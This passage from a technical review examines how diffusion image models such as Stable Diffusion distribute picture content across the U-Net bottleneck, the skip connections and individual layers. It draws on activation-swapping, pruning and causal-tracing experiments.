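The procedure also uses more than the vector to produce a picture. It changes the noisy image until the network's encoder produces matching averages, and those changes also reach the decoder through the skip connections. The whole denoiser then fills in everything the vector leaves open. The procedure recomputes the target's vector at each noise level instead of using one fixed vector throughout, although the stability of the code suggests that mainly the vector's length changes. The experiment shows how much one can infer about a picture from the bottleneck, not how much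 the decoder takes from it during ordinary generation. The amount one can infer also varies from picture to picture. For some targets the samples are all close variations on the original, while for others they differ much more.

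## The view that the work is split across layers

Most research on the bottleneck began with that layer and looked for what it could do. In *Latent Spaces Beyond Synthesis* (formerly *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*), Schaerf (2025) instead tested each layer of several text-to-image models in turn and found none that determines the whole picture. Some layers seemed to set the composition, others the content, and others the colours and surface detail. Schaerf concludes that the idea of a single latent space, which scholars of art and media adopted from GANs and VAEs, doesn't fit diffusion models.

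### Strict and broad synthesis

The argument builds on a philosophical account of language models. *The Computational Search for Unity* (Fazi, 2024) uses "synthesis" to mean putting things together, although people who call AI output "synthetic" usually mean that it is artificial. The paper argues that a language model builds an internal reality of its own, "a togetherness of distributed representations". *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (Fazi, 2025) adds that this unity belongs to a structure, not a self, and that the network encodes meaning in statistical patterns spread throughout it.

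Fazi uses "distributed" in its older sense, so the description would fit a GAN as well as a diffusion model. Schaerf therefore distinguishes strict synthesis, where one space holds nearly the whole output, from broad synthesis, where the parts hold it only in combination. Schaerf argues that diffusion models achieve only broad synthesis.

Almost any network meets the broad definition, because all of its activations together determine its output. To establish anything specific about diffusion models, the argument also needs evidence that no compact space is sufficient by itself and that the layers that share the work have distinct roles.

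### Four tests for a latent space

Schaerf's description of the latent space in a GAN or VAE yields four tests for any candidate in a diffusion model:

- **Density:** the space packs an image into few numbers.
- **Smoothness:** nearby points give similar images.
- **Organisation:** moving in one direction changes one property, for example turning a black-and-white picture into a colour one.
- **Relevance:** a point in the space determines the picture, up to some noise.

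The evidence for smoothness and organisation is strongest for the bottleneck, where Kwon and colleagues could gradually add a smile by moving in one direction. In the 2024 essay, Schaerf accepts this as evidence that h-space is meaningfully organised, but also cites contrary evidence from a study with Alfarano and Postma of how models represent colours. They found that colours that look similar to people had similar representations in StyleGAN, a well-known GAN, but not in the diffusion model spaces they examined.

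It is also doubtful that Stable Diffusion's bottleneck is a dense summary. It holds more than 100 times as many numbers as a GAN's code, and Schaerf suspects that few of them matter for any one picture. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that 512 averages constrain most of a picture, which suggests that a bottleneck can hold a denser summary, at least in their small model.

The bottleneck is limited as a compact representation of the image, mainly because it takes new values at every timestep and the skip connections carry information past it. It is also a grid of vectors, in which the top-left vector mainly describes the top left of the image, whereas a GAN's code has no spatial layout.

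Among the other candidates, the text embedding fails the relevance test because one prompt can produce many different pictures from different starting noise. The autoencoder's compressed image passes, but it is still laid out like an image, and the denoiser only finishes producing it at the last step.

The starting noise passes the relevance test under DDIM, but it isn't dense and seems poorly organised. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) tested this with five image generators trained on 64×64 photographs of celebrities. They treated a heavily noised photograph as the diffusion model's code and trained linear maps to translate it into the other models' codes. The resulting pictures were barely better than those from a baseline that assigned each photograph a random code. Linear probes for attributes such as gender also did poorly on the noised photographs,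 but reached about 80% accuracy on the codes of three of the other models.

### Swapping one layer at a time

Schaerf applied activation patching to two images generated in parallel, the original and the edit. Schaerf copied one layer's activations from the edit's run into the original's run at every timestep, and repeated this for every layer in the model.

Suppose O shows a red car in the middle of a street and E shows a blue bicycle at the left of a beach. If a swap moves the car to the left, the layer affects composition. If the car becomes a bicycle, the layer affects content, and if the car only turns blue, the layer affects the surface. A swap at a layer that holds a complete representation would turn all of O into E.

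Schaerf reports that no layer did this. In nearly every model, one or more layers controlled composition, one or more controlled content, and one or more controlled surface details and colours. The positions of these layers varied:

| Model | Type of denoiser | Where the important layers are |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | Late encoder, with surface layers before content layers |
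| Stable Diffusion 2 | U-Net | Late encoder |
| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net | Bottleneck and early decoder |
| Kandinsky | U-Net | Decoder |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux | Transformer | Composition and content layers, but none specific to the surface |

Most of the models had their content layers before their surface layers, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the reverse order. *Revelio* (2025), which used a different method, also reports that what a diffusion layer captures, from local colour patterns to object pose, varies with both depth and architecture.

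Schaerf argues that a single narrow code was too restrictive for the range of pictures people now want, and that attention, skip connections and repeated denoising removed the need for one, which let the layers specialise. This explanation is plausible, but the swaps don't test it. A test would need models that differ in only one of these features, whereas the models here also differ in training data and text encoders.

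### How far the swaps support the argument

The essay presents the cross-model results as example pictures and does not measure them. Each role can belong to "one or more" layers, and a U-Net has dozens of layers, so someone looking for a composition layer has many chances to find one. A stronger test would swap each layer across hundreds of image pairs and automatically score how far the layout, objects and colours of O moved towards those of E. It would also show whether each layer affects one of the three much more than the others, as it should if layers specialise.

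For the full set-up, Schaerf refers readers to *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025), written with three colleagues. The paper covers Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 and a faster "Turbo" version, but not Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux, so it cannot support the comparison across architectures. The researchers swapped only the skip connections and the bottleneck, and started both runs from the same noise. They used automatic scores for prompt-following and preservation of structure to compare their editing method with rival methods, not to measure what each layer does.

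The two works also use the word "content" differently. In the paper, it generally means the structure of an object, as opposed to its colours, textures and patterns. The essay separates composition from content, so a "content" layer in the paper could be a "composition" layer in the essay. Schaerf and colleagues acknowledge that the terms have no precise definition.

The failure to find a sufficient layer is also weaker evidence than it seems. A layer could hold a complete description of E and still fail to produce it, because the later layers also receive conflicting information from O's prompt and, in a U-Net, from O's skip connections. Swapping single layers can also miss combinations. For example, Schaerf and colleagues found one skip connection that changed little when swapped alone but determined the spatial structure when swapped together with its neighbour.

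Some layers, however, are sufficient because of the network's architecture. The last layer outputs the noise estimate, so if both runs start from the same noise and use DDIM, copying that output at every timestep must turn O into E. The claim that no layer is responsible for the whole output therefore makes sense only for layers well before the end, or for part of a layer's activations. The same problem arises at every transformer block, so the result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux may depend heavily on whether a swap replaces a block's whole output or only what the block adds.

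Position labels such as "bottleneck" aren't fully comparable between models either. *An analysis of representation similarities in latent diffusion models* (Loos, 2025) lists the shapes of the blocks in several versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5 has four encoder blocks and an 8×8 bottleneck for a 512×512 picture. Stable Diffusion XL has three encoder blocks and a 32×32 bottleneck for a 1024×1024 picture. Its bottleneck contains about 1.3 million numbers, 16 times as many as in version 1.5.

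As a result, each position in XL's bottleneck covers a 32×32-pixel area of the picture. The skip connections that mattered most in the earlier versions have a 16×16 grid for a 512×512 picture, so each of their positions also covers 32×32 pixels. The important layers may therefore have moved less than the table suggests, although XL has no coarser level below its bottleneck, and the layers still differ in whether they come before or after the middle of the network.

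These problems don't refute the idea that layers specialise, but they make any account of which layers play which role provisional. The evidence also doesn't directly conflict with the editing results at the bottleneck. Kwon, Haas and Kadkhodaie and their colleagues mainly studied pixel-based models without prompts, whereas Schaerf studied large text-to-image models. The bottleneck could summarise much of the picture in the simpler models but much less in the larger ones.

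### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Schaerf also uses the differences in position to challenge a well-known claim about neural networks in general. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which the training data are the shadows and the networks gradually recover the world that casts them. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions.

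Two networks can number their activations in completely different ways, so Huh and colleagues compare the distances between inputs instead. For each image $x_i$, they find the $k$ other images that network $f$ represents most similarly, a set written $S_f(x_i)$. They do the same for network $g$ and calculate the overlap:

$$m(x_i) = \frac{1}{k}\,\bigl|S_f(x_i)\cap S_g(x_i)\bigr|$$

With $k=10$, two networks that have four of an image's ten nearest neighbours in common score 0.4 for that image. The final score is the average over all images. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues give the vision model the images and the language model their captions.

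Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, but the highest similarity score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Random neighbours among the 1,024 image–caption pairs would give about 0.01, so the similarity is above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

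Other researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations, and that the convergence hypothesis needs to better explain what makes a representation about something.

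Schaerf objects that even if diffusion models have similar components, their internal arrangement is fundamentally different. But the hypothesis is about distances between inputs and does not specify which layer produces them. When Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models, they calculated the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest, so two models could get a perfect score even if the matching layers were in the encoder of one and the decoder of the other.

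Similar content appears at different depths in other networks. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared two kinds of image classifier and found that many of the convolutional network's lower layers resembled a smaller set of the transformer's lowest layers. Language models show a more regular pattern. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) applied the same nearest-neighbour score to every pair of layers in 24 language models, using 2,048 web texts.

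For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, models from different companies, shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Wolfram and Schein conclude that language models go through largely the same sequence of representations, "stretched and squeezed" to fit each architecture.

Stretching could explain why a role appears earlier in one diffusion model than in another, but not why two roles appear in the opposite order. The most interesting part of Schaerf's evidence is therefore Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the surface layers come before the content layers. If measurements confirmed that order, diffusion models would lack the shared sequence found in language models. The hypothesis of Huh and colleagues could still hold, because it doesn't require a shared sequence.

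Evidence against the hypothesis itself would have to show that capable diffusion models differ in which things they represent as similar. Huh and colleagues didn't test this, because none of their 78 vision models was a diffusion model. Badrinath and colleagues did include one, but they compared noised images rather than the denoiser's activations, and they suggest studying h-space in future work.

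The colour comparison in Schaerf's 2024 essay is more relevant than the position of the layers. Huh and colleagues use colour as a test case, and show that models of which colours occur together in images and models of which colour words occur together in text both roughly reproduce the similarities that people see. If diffusion models don't reproduce them, they differ in a way that the hypothesis rules out in the long run. But colour is only one property, and Schaerf describes the research as very preliminary.

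## How much of the image passes through the bottleneck

The two views conflict most directly over the effect of copying the bottleneck's activations from one run into another. In models trained on faces, this transfers much of the other person's appearance, but in Stable Diffusion it hardly changes the image. Both results can be right, because the decoder also receives information about the image through the skip connections, and models may differ in how much they send by each route.

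### A four-number image

A toy network receives an image A of four pixels with brightness (8, 6, 3, 3) on a scale from 0 to 10. It sends the average, 5, through its bottleneck and the differences from the average, (3, 1, −2, −2), through a skip connection. The decoder adds the two and recovers A exactly.

This bottleneck is meaningful because its one number is the overall brightness. It is also editable, since adding 1 or 2 to that number brightens any picture by the same amount. A smile offset in h-space similarly works on many faces and at different strengths.

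But the bottleneck is not sufficient. Let picture B be (1, 1, 5, 5), with average 3 and differences (−2, −2, 2, 2). Copying B's average into A's run gives (6, 4, 1, 1), a darker version of A that is still brighter on the left. Copying B's differences instead gives (3, 3, 7, 7), with B's layout and A's overall brightness.

How much of A passes through the bottleneck depends on the measure. A decoder given only the average would output (5, 5, 5, 5), with a total squared error of 18. A decoder given nothing would output zeros, with an error of 118. By squared error, the average therefore accounts for 85% of A, although it contains no information about the layout.

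Unlike the toy's skip connection, those in real U-Nets can carry the same information as the bottleneck, which matters for swaps. If the toy's skip connection carried all four pixel values, the decoder could copy them, and overwriting the average would change nothing even though the average would still be readable.

The information from the two routes also has to be compatible. Copying the average of a nearly black picture, (1, 1, 1, 1), into A's run gives (4, 2, −1, −1), which is impossible because brightness can't be negative. A real decoder combines the routes with learned layers instead of adding them, but it can also produce bad results from a combination that never occurred in training.

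### Moving a face through the bottleneck

Jeong and colleagues asked whether the bottleneck alone specifies a picture's content, as a GAN's code does. They ran DDIM backwards from two photographs of faces to find the starting noise for each. They then regenerated the first photograph, the host, while replacing its bottleneck activations with those of the second, the donor, from timestep 1,000 down to 400. They used the asymmetric rule of Kwon and colleagues, which alters only the clean-image guess.

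The resulting pictures showed the donor's face with the host's colours and background, but they were badly distorted. Adding the donor's activations to the host's, instead of replacing them, caused much less distortion.

Jeong and colleagues suspected a mismatch with the skip connections. Within one run, the norm (overall size) of the bottleneck's activations correlates with that of the matching skip connection at roughly 0.3 or more, most strongly near pure noise. Between different pictures, the correlation is about zero. Simply replacing one picture's bottleneck activations with another's therefore breaks a relationship that the decoder normally encounters, much like the black picture's average in the toy example.

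Their remedy is to rescale the donor's activations $h_t^{c}$ to the host's norm and then move only part of the way towards them:

$$\tilde h_t = \text{Slerp}\left(h_t,\; \frac{\lVert h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_t^{c}\rVert}\,h_t^{c},\; \gamma\right)$$

Slerp, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc instead of a straight line, so the mixture keeps the host's norm. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the host's activations, and setting it to 1 gives the donor's. Jeong and colleagues set it to 0.3, but the effect builds up because each altered step changes the noisy image that the next step uses to compute its bottleneck. If nothing were lost between steps, the host's share would fall to $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, after ten steps.

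The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures quality by comparing generated pictures with real ones, and lower is better. Adding the activations gave an FID of 49.9, mixing them along a straight line gave 36.9, and mixing them along the arc gave 32.1. The arc also preserved the donor's identity best, according to a face-recognition network. Raising $\gamma$ above 0.6 made the pictures worse without making the face more like the donor's, which suggests a limit to how much of a person's identity the bottleneck can transfer.

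Fifty people then looked at blended pictures and chose which photograph each attribute had come from:

| Attribute | Answers naming the donor |
|---|---|
| Glasses | 94% |
| Jaw line | 75% |
| Nose | 72% |
| Expression | 63% |
| Eyes | 56% |
| Make-up | 9% |
| Skin colour | 6% |
| Hair colour | 4% |

The bottleneck seems to carry shape and very little colour. The method may exaggerate this division, though, because its calibration step restores features of the host image, such as make-up and hair colour.

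What moves also depends on the training data. In a model trained on churches, the rough shape of the building moved, and in one trained on bedrooms, the layout of the room did, including the position of the bed. Jeong and colleagues also show the method working on a model trained on ImageNet in their supplementary experiments. They found that donor pictures unlike anything in the training data produced completely distorted results, and concluded that the bottleneck is not a universal representation.

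In the same experiments, mixing the two pictures' skip connections instead gave no meaningful result, and injecting the donor's activations at layers after the bottleneck caused artefacts and lost the donor's content. An earlier version of the paper, *Training-free Style Transfer Emerges from h-space in Diffusion models* (2023), states that the bottleneck contains the content and the skip connections convey the style.

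### Swapping layers in Stable Diffusion

Schaerf and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. They generated a donor picture from one prompt and saved its activations at every timestep. They then started again from the same noise with a different prompt, and overwrote either the bottleneck or a group of three skip connections with the saved values. The paper calls its most important group both the "second" and the "third", so it is safer to identify the groups by grid size, here for a 512×512 picture:

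| What they swapped | Grid | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 8×8 | Almost imperceptible |
| Skip connections nearest the bottleneck | 8×8 | Limited |
| Next group outwards | 16×16 | A coherent mixture of the two pictures |
| Next group outwards | 32×32 | Random distortions |
| Outermost group | 64×64 | Similar to blending raw pixels |

In an example from Schaerf and colleagues, the donor image was an elephant on the savannah and the host was a zebra. Swapping the 16×16 group of skip connections produced an image with the elephant's silhouette and the donor's landscape, but with the zebra's stripes and the host's colours. The researchers conclude that content passes through these skip connections while style stays on the main path.

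However, the main path carries more than the bottleneck's output. By the time the decoder reaches the 16×16 stage, it has also received the 8×8 skip connections and more input from the prompt through cross-attention. The host's stripes could have come from any of these sources, but swapping the bottleneck did not change them, so it was probably not their main source.

Most of the effect came from two of the three 16×16 connections. The one nearest the bottleneck transferred only the outline of the foreground when swapped alone, and the two together determined the layout of the whole picture.

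In a style transfer benchmark, swapping both connections instead of one preserved more of the original picture but matched the style prompt less closely. The perceptual difference from the original fell from 0.67 to 0.57, and the score for matching the style prompt fell from 28.55 to 26.27.

The two connections that carry the layout are not compact either. Each has 1280×16×16 = 327,680 numbers, four times as many as the bottleneck. But when Schaerf and colleagues displayed the channels of one connection as small images, over 90% showed the same shape, with different or inverted brightness. The layout may therefore need far fewer numbers than the connection has.

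A pilot experiment by Jeong and colleagues complicates the contrast between face models and Stable Diffusion. They tried their injection method in Stable Diffusion 2 with pairs of prompts, such as a woman and a muscular man, or two kinds of robot. It worked "somewhat similarly", though less clearly than in the pixel-based models, and they thought the bottleneck carried more of the meaning in Stable Diffusion 2 than in those models.

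The results depended on which of the two passes of classifier-free guidance was changed. Changing only the pass without the prompt worked badly. At the guidance scale of 9, the final noise estimate is nine times the estimate with the prompt minus eight times the estimate without it. Because the estimate without the prompt is subtracted, changing it alone pushes the picture away from the donor, which probably explains the failure. Changing only the pass with the prompt worked better, and changing both passes gave similar results.

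### Removing the middle of the network

Kim, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BK-SDM*, found that they could delete the whole middle stage of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which computes the bottleneck, without ruining the pictures. This suggests that the bottleneck is not essential to the model. They wanted to make the model smaller and faster, and the deletion cut the U-Net from 859.5 to 762.5 million weights.

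They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, without retraining it, on 30,000 captions from a standard collection of photographs. The FID worsened from 13.05 to 15.60. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier finds the pictures recognisable and varied, fell from 36.76 to 32.33. For many prompts, the loss in quality was hard to see. Surkov and colleagues likewise found that the middle block has a weak effect in SDXL Turbo.

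Removing the middle stage still leaves a route through the bottleneck, though. The last encoder stage and the first decoder stage also work on an 8×8 grid, so the encoder's output can pass straight to the decoder. The experiment shows that the middle stage adds little to what it receives, but its input could still contain a good summary of the picture.

Kim and colleagues also removed the innermost encoder and decoder stages, which takes out the 8×8 level altogether, along with some blocks elsewhere. This model needed retraining, but only on 220,000 captioned pictures, compared with over two billion for the original. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1:

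| Version | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | Match to prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.93 | 35.93 | 0.3075 |
| Without the middle stage, retrained | 14.84 | 37.29 | 0.3093 |
| Fewer blocks per stage, retrained | 15.85 | 31.70 | 0.2868 |
| Fewer blocks and no middle or innermost stages, retrained | 15.68 | 31.64 | 0.2897 |

In the last two rows, removing the 8×8 level makes almost no further difference once the network has lost blocks at every level. In the corresponding versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the additional cuts worsen the results somewhat more, raising the FID from 15.76 to 17.12. Stable Diffusion can therefore work without its 8×8 level, but the original model could still have relied on the deleted stages, because retraining may have moved their work to others.

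Kim and colleagues also set individual skip connections to zero and found the inner ones "very robust" to this, which fits the weak effect of the 8×8 swaps. In Stable Diffusion, the whole 8×8 level, both the bottleneck and the connections around it, seems to matter less than the larger grids.

None of these scores measures whether a particular picture stays the same. If deleting the middle stage turned every brown dog into an equally convincing black one, FID might barely change. Measuring what the stage contributes to an individual picture would require comparing pictures made with and without it from the same noise and prompt.

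### Rescaling the two routes

In *FreeU*, Si, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept every layer and changed the strength of each route. At each decoder stage, just before the main path joins a skip connection, they multiplied the main path's activations by a factor $b$ and the skip connection's by a factor $s$. They varied each factor from 0.6 to 1.4 while holding the other at 1.

The main path had by far the larger effect. At $b = 0.6$ the pictures were full of noise, and at $b = 1.4$ they were very clean, while changing $s$ made little difference. The skip connections mostly contained high-frequency patterns, such as edges and textures, which change quickly from one grid position to the next. Si and colleagues conclude that the main path does most of the denoising and the skip connections mainly add fine detail.

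This is consistent with the finding that skip connections carry the layout, because the layout depends on the pattern of the differences, which rescaling preserves and swapping replaces. In the toy network, multiplying A's differences by 1.4 gives (9.2, 6.4, 2.2, 2.2), a picture with stronger contrast that is still bright on the left.

"High frequency" is also relative to the grid. Neighbouring positions on a 16×16 grid are 32 pixels apart in a 512×512 image, so a pattern that changes quickly from one position to the next could easily follow the outline of a whole object, such as an elephant.

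The result is weak evidence either way about the bottleneck. Si and colleagues use "backbone" to mean the entire main path, including the decoder layers and everything added to them from the prompt. Strengthening it at later decoder stages can improve a picture without depending on the 8×8 grid.

The finished method strengthens only half of the main path's channels, because strengthening all of them smoothed away texture. It also weakens the lowest frequencies in the skip connections. In a study with 120 participants, it received about 86% of the votes for image quality against unmodified Stable Diffusion. This supports the method as a way to improve images, but it isn't evidence of where the network carries their content.

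### Noisy samples and effective edits

Kwon and colleagues could use one offset at many timesteps, which suggests that the bottleneck's code is stable. However, in *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) found that activations sampled directly from the bottleneck of a text-to-image model were "noisy and inconsistent" from one timestep to the next. They point out that a carefully trained offset can be consistent even when the raw activations are not.

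Kadkhodaie and colleagues reported stable vectors after averaging over the grid and over many draws of noise, which fits this explanation. Averaging can reveal a steady signal that is hard to see in a single sample, so these vectors do not show that the decoder receives a clean code at each step.

Zeng and colleagues worked around the noise by using a latent consistency model, a version of a diffusion model trained to go from a noisy image almost directly to the finished one. They recorded the bottleneck only at the first step. To isolate the effect of the prompt, they compared runs that started from the same noise and averaged the differences over several noise samples.

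When Zeng and colleagues removed words for gender from descriptions of people at work, the bottleneck activations for pilots and engineers were further from those for the female descriptions than from those for the male ones. Under 2% of the pictures for each profession showed women. For teachers, the two distances were almost equal, and 58% of the pictures showed women.

Changing the bottleneck's activations also changed the image. Zeng and colleagues sampled activations for thousands of food captions, grouped them automatically, and added a group's average vector to the bottleneck while the model generated "a photo of food". One vector produced a square plate, another produced bread, and adding the vectors for square plates and pots together produced a square pot.

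Adding a vector differs from a swap because the host's own activations remain and the sum can be larger than usual. There are also only a few examples. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a text-to-image model's decoder ignores its bottleneck.

In one-step generation, *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) looks up existing pictures related to the prompt, computes their bottleneck activations, and blends these into the new picture's activations along an arc. Without retraining, this gave a "modest improvement" in how well pictures followed their prompts. Because the improvement was small, the method then trains another network to do the blending.

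### Codes added by design

A compact code in a diffusion model need not have the bottleneck's limits. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) built such a code into the model from the start. They used a separate encoder to turn the clean image into a vector $z$ of 512 numbers, with no spatial layout, and gave the denoiser this vector at every timestep. They trained the two networks together on the usual noise-prediction error, so the encoder learned to supply information that made the noise easier to estimate.

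The code enters by rescaling activations throughout the U-Net:

$$\text{AdaGN}(h,t,z) = z_s\big(t_s\,\text{GroupNorm}(h) + t_b\big)$$

GroupNorm standardises a layer's activations $h$. The factors $t_s$ and $t_b$ depend on the timestep, and $z_s$, which is computed from the code, contains one scaling factor per channel. The code is a single vector, but it can therefore influence layers on both sides of the bottleneck throughout the run.

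The rest of the picture is in the starting noise. Preechakul and colleagues find this noise by running DDIM backwards, conditioned on the code. When they kept a face's code and drew new noise, the person and the overall appearance stayed the same, and only minor details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed. A different code gave a completely different person, with a different face shape and lighting.

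The two together reconstruct a photograph almost exactly. In an ordinary DDIM model, the noise alone is a much poorer description of the photograph. Pictures made by mixing the noise from two photographs kept the general composition and background colours but resembled neither person.

So 512 numbers can specify nearly everything one would mention in describing a face, while the noise supplies the details. This added code is close to a compact representation in the strict sense. Unlike h-space, it comes from the clean picture. The model has to compute the bottleneck from the noisy image at each step, so near the start of a run, when that image is almost pure noise, the bottleneck cannot contain details that the model has not yet determined.

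Zhang, Zhao and Lin (2022), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning from Pre-trained Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added a code to a pretrained model without changing its weights. They reason that noise destroys information, so many clean pictures could have produced a given noisy one, and the best a denoiser can do is predict their average. If it were given the actual picture, its prediction would be different.

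An encoder and an additional network learn to predict this difference from a code of, for example, 512 numbers. The more of the difference the code accounts for, the more closely the result matches the original picture. Here too, the original noise is optional but helps to recover minor details. An external compact code can thus guide an ordinary denoiser that has none of its own.

Traub (2022) made a similar addition to latent diffusion in *Representation Learning with Diffusion Models*, arguing that diffusion models "by design, lack a meaningful representation space". The editing results for h-space suggest that this claim is too strong. Lu (2024), in *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation*, criticises the original diffusion autoencoder for relying on a single vector.

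### Why the experiments disagree

The conflict may come partly from how the researchers ran their swaps. Jeong and colleagues used the asymmetric sampling rule, which Schaerf and colleagues do not mention. But Haas and colleagues edited faces through the bottleneck without that rule, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The starting noise also matters. The face experiments combined two photographs with different noise, whereas both runs in the Stable Diffusion swaps began from the same noise. The swaps therefore couldn't show which layer carried a feature that the noise had already determined.

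Text conditioning seems to be the most important difference between the models themselves. A face model has no prompt, so only the host's skip connections and noisy image can counteract a donor's bottleneck. In Stable Diffusion, the host's prompt also enters the decoder after the bottleneck, at the 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64 stages. If the bottleneck encodes an elephant but the prompt specifies a zebra at each of these stages, the output may well show a zebra.

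That explains the layout less well than it explains why the animal stays the same. A prompt such as "a zebra" doesn't specify where the animal stands, yet the layout changed with the 16×16 skip connections in Stable Diffusion and with the bottleneck in the bedroom model.

The training data are probably part of the explanation, since a summary is easier to form when every picture is an aligned face. But they can't be all of it, because bottleneck injection also worked on churches, bedrooms and ImageNet. The ImageNet evidence is only a few example pictures, though, and ImageNet is much narrower than the captioned web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion.

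How much of the image each grid position covers depends on whether the model works on pixels or on compressed images. In a 256×256 pixel-based face model, each position in the 8×8 bottleneck covers 32×32 pixels. In Stable Diffusion, each bottleneck position covers 64×64 pixels, and each position in the 16×16 skip connections covers 32×32. Layout may be easiest to represent at about 32×32 pixels per position, wherever in the network that scale occurs. But Jeong and colleagues suggested that compression makes Stable Diffusion's bottleneck richer in meaning, while the swap's nearly invisible effect implies the opposite.

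Size is the hardest difference to assess. A large network can carry the same information by several routes, which could hide the effect of a bottleneck swap. Kim and colleagues removed 62% of the U-Net's weights and still got usable pictures, which suggests a good deal of redundancy. But the 16×16 swaps show that not every route in Stable Diffusion is redundant.

Experiments that change one factor at a time could separate these explanations. Running the Stable Diffusion swaps with an empty prompt and two different starting noises would show how much the text matters. Rombach and colleagues have released a latent diffusion model trained only on faces. If swapping its bottleneck transferred the donor's face, compression could not explain the weak bottleneck in Stable Diffusion.

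## Whether an attribute such as style is held by a few layers or many

A few layers might determine one attribute of a picture, such as its style, even if no single layer determines the whole picture. In one experiment on Stable Diffusion, many different layers could each restore a missing attribute. In a later experiment, partly by the same researchers, changing the prompt at only two or three layers altered an attribute. Both results can be true of the same network, although the first suggests that control of an attribute is spread across many layers and the second that it is concentrated in a few.

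### Restoring one layer at a time

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a form of activation patching that other researchers had used to look for facts in language models. The method spoils part of the prompt and then tests which layers can repair the picture. For the caption "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it works like this:

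1. Generate the picture normally and save every layer's activations at every timestep (the clean run).
2. Add random noise to the word embedding for "Van Gogh" and generate again. The picture no longer has the right style (the corrupted run).
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one layer's activations at every timestep with those from the clean run (the restored run).
4. Use CLIP to score how well the restored picture matches the original caption.

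The third and fourth steps are repeated for each of the U-Net's 70 layers, so one caption requires 72 pictures. The effect of layer $i$ is

$$\left|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}}_i, c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\right|$$

where $c$ is the caption. The second score is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues compared layers by the first score alone.

They also needed a threshold for calling a layer "causal". For ten prompts per attribute, people judged whether each restored picture was faithful to its caption. The researchers set the threshold at the lowest average score among the layers that worked for all ten prompts. They applied it to 168 captions about objects, 560 about style, 560 about colour and 56 about actions. They left out viewpoint and counting because the unaltered model often got these wrong.

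Layers throughout the U-Net passed the threshold, most densely in the decoder, and the set of layers differed between attributes. These are some of the examples:

| Attribute | A layer that restores it | A layer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Convolutional layer, second encoder stage | First cross-attention layer |
| Style | First self-attention layer | Cross-attention layer, third encoder stage |
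| Colour | Feedforward layer, second encoder stage | Feedforward layer, middle stage |
| Action | Cross-attention layer, middle stage | Cross-attention layer, third encoder stage |

The first self-attention layer passed the threshold for style only, and the middle cross-attention layer passed it for action only. These differences are more informative than the total number of layers that pass, because the totals depend on the threshold, which differs between attributes.

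In a stricter version of the test, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire caption with noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring the convolutional layer in the second encoder stage still brought back the right object. The layer's activations evidently carry enough information by that point to produce the object without further input from the text.

The paper describes knowledge of these attributes as "distributed" in the sense that many layers can each restore an attribute. This is almost the opposite of a distributed representation as defined earlier, where the content can be recovered only from several layers together. A layer that restores the airplane by itself is sufficient for the airplane, at least when the starting noise and the rest of the run are favourable.

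### A single layer in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues ran the same test on the 24 layers of Stable Diffusion's text encoder and found that only the first self-attention layer could repair the picture, at the last token of the corrupted phrase ("Gogh" in the example). This held for objects, style, colour and action.

They used this finding to edit the model. A single formula adjusts one weight matrix in that layer so that "Van Gogh" leads to the same output as a more general phrase. The edit takes less than a second. Applying the same formula to the text encoder's other self-attention layers had no useful effect. After an edit covering 50 artists, the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

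The edit shows where the model processes the artist's name, but it doesn't show where the model stores the ability to paint in that style. When Basu and colleagues asked the edited model for a "Starry night painting", which doesn't mention Van Gogh, the style could still appear. They acknowledge that the concepts remain in the U-Net and that some prompts might elicit them.

### Changing the prompt at a few layers

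Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated causal tracing on other models and got less consistent results. Many U-Net layers could restore an attribute in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only about 5% could in SDXL. That is still at least seven layers, since SDXL has 70 cross-attention and 70 self-attention layers. In DeepFloyd, which works on pixels, no U-Net layer had a strong effect.

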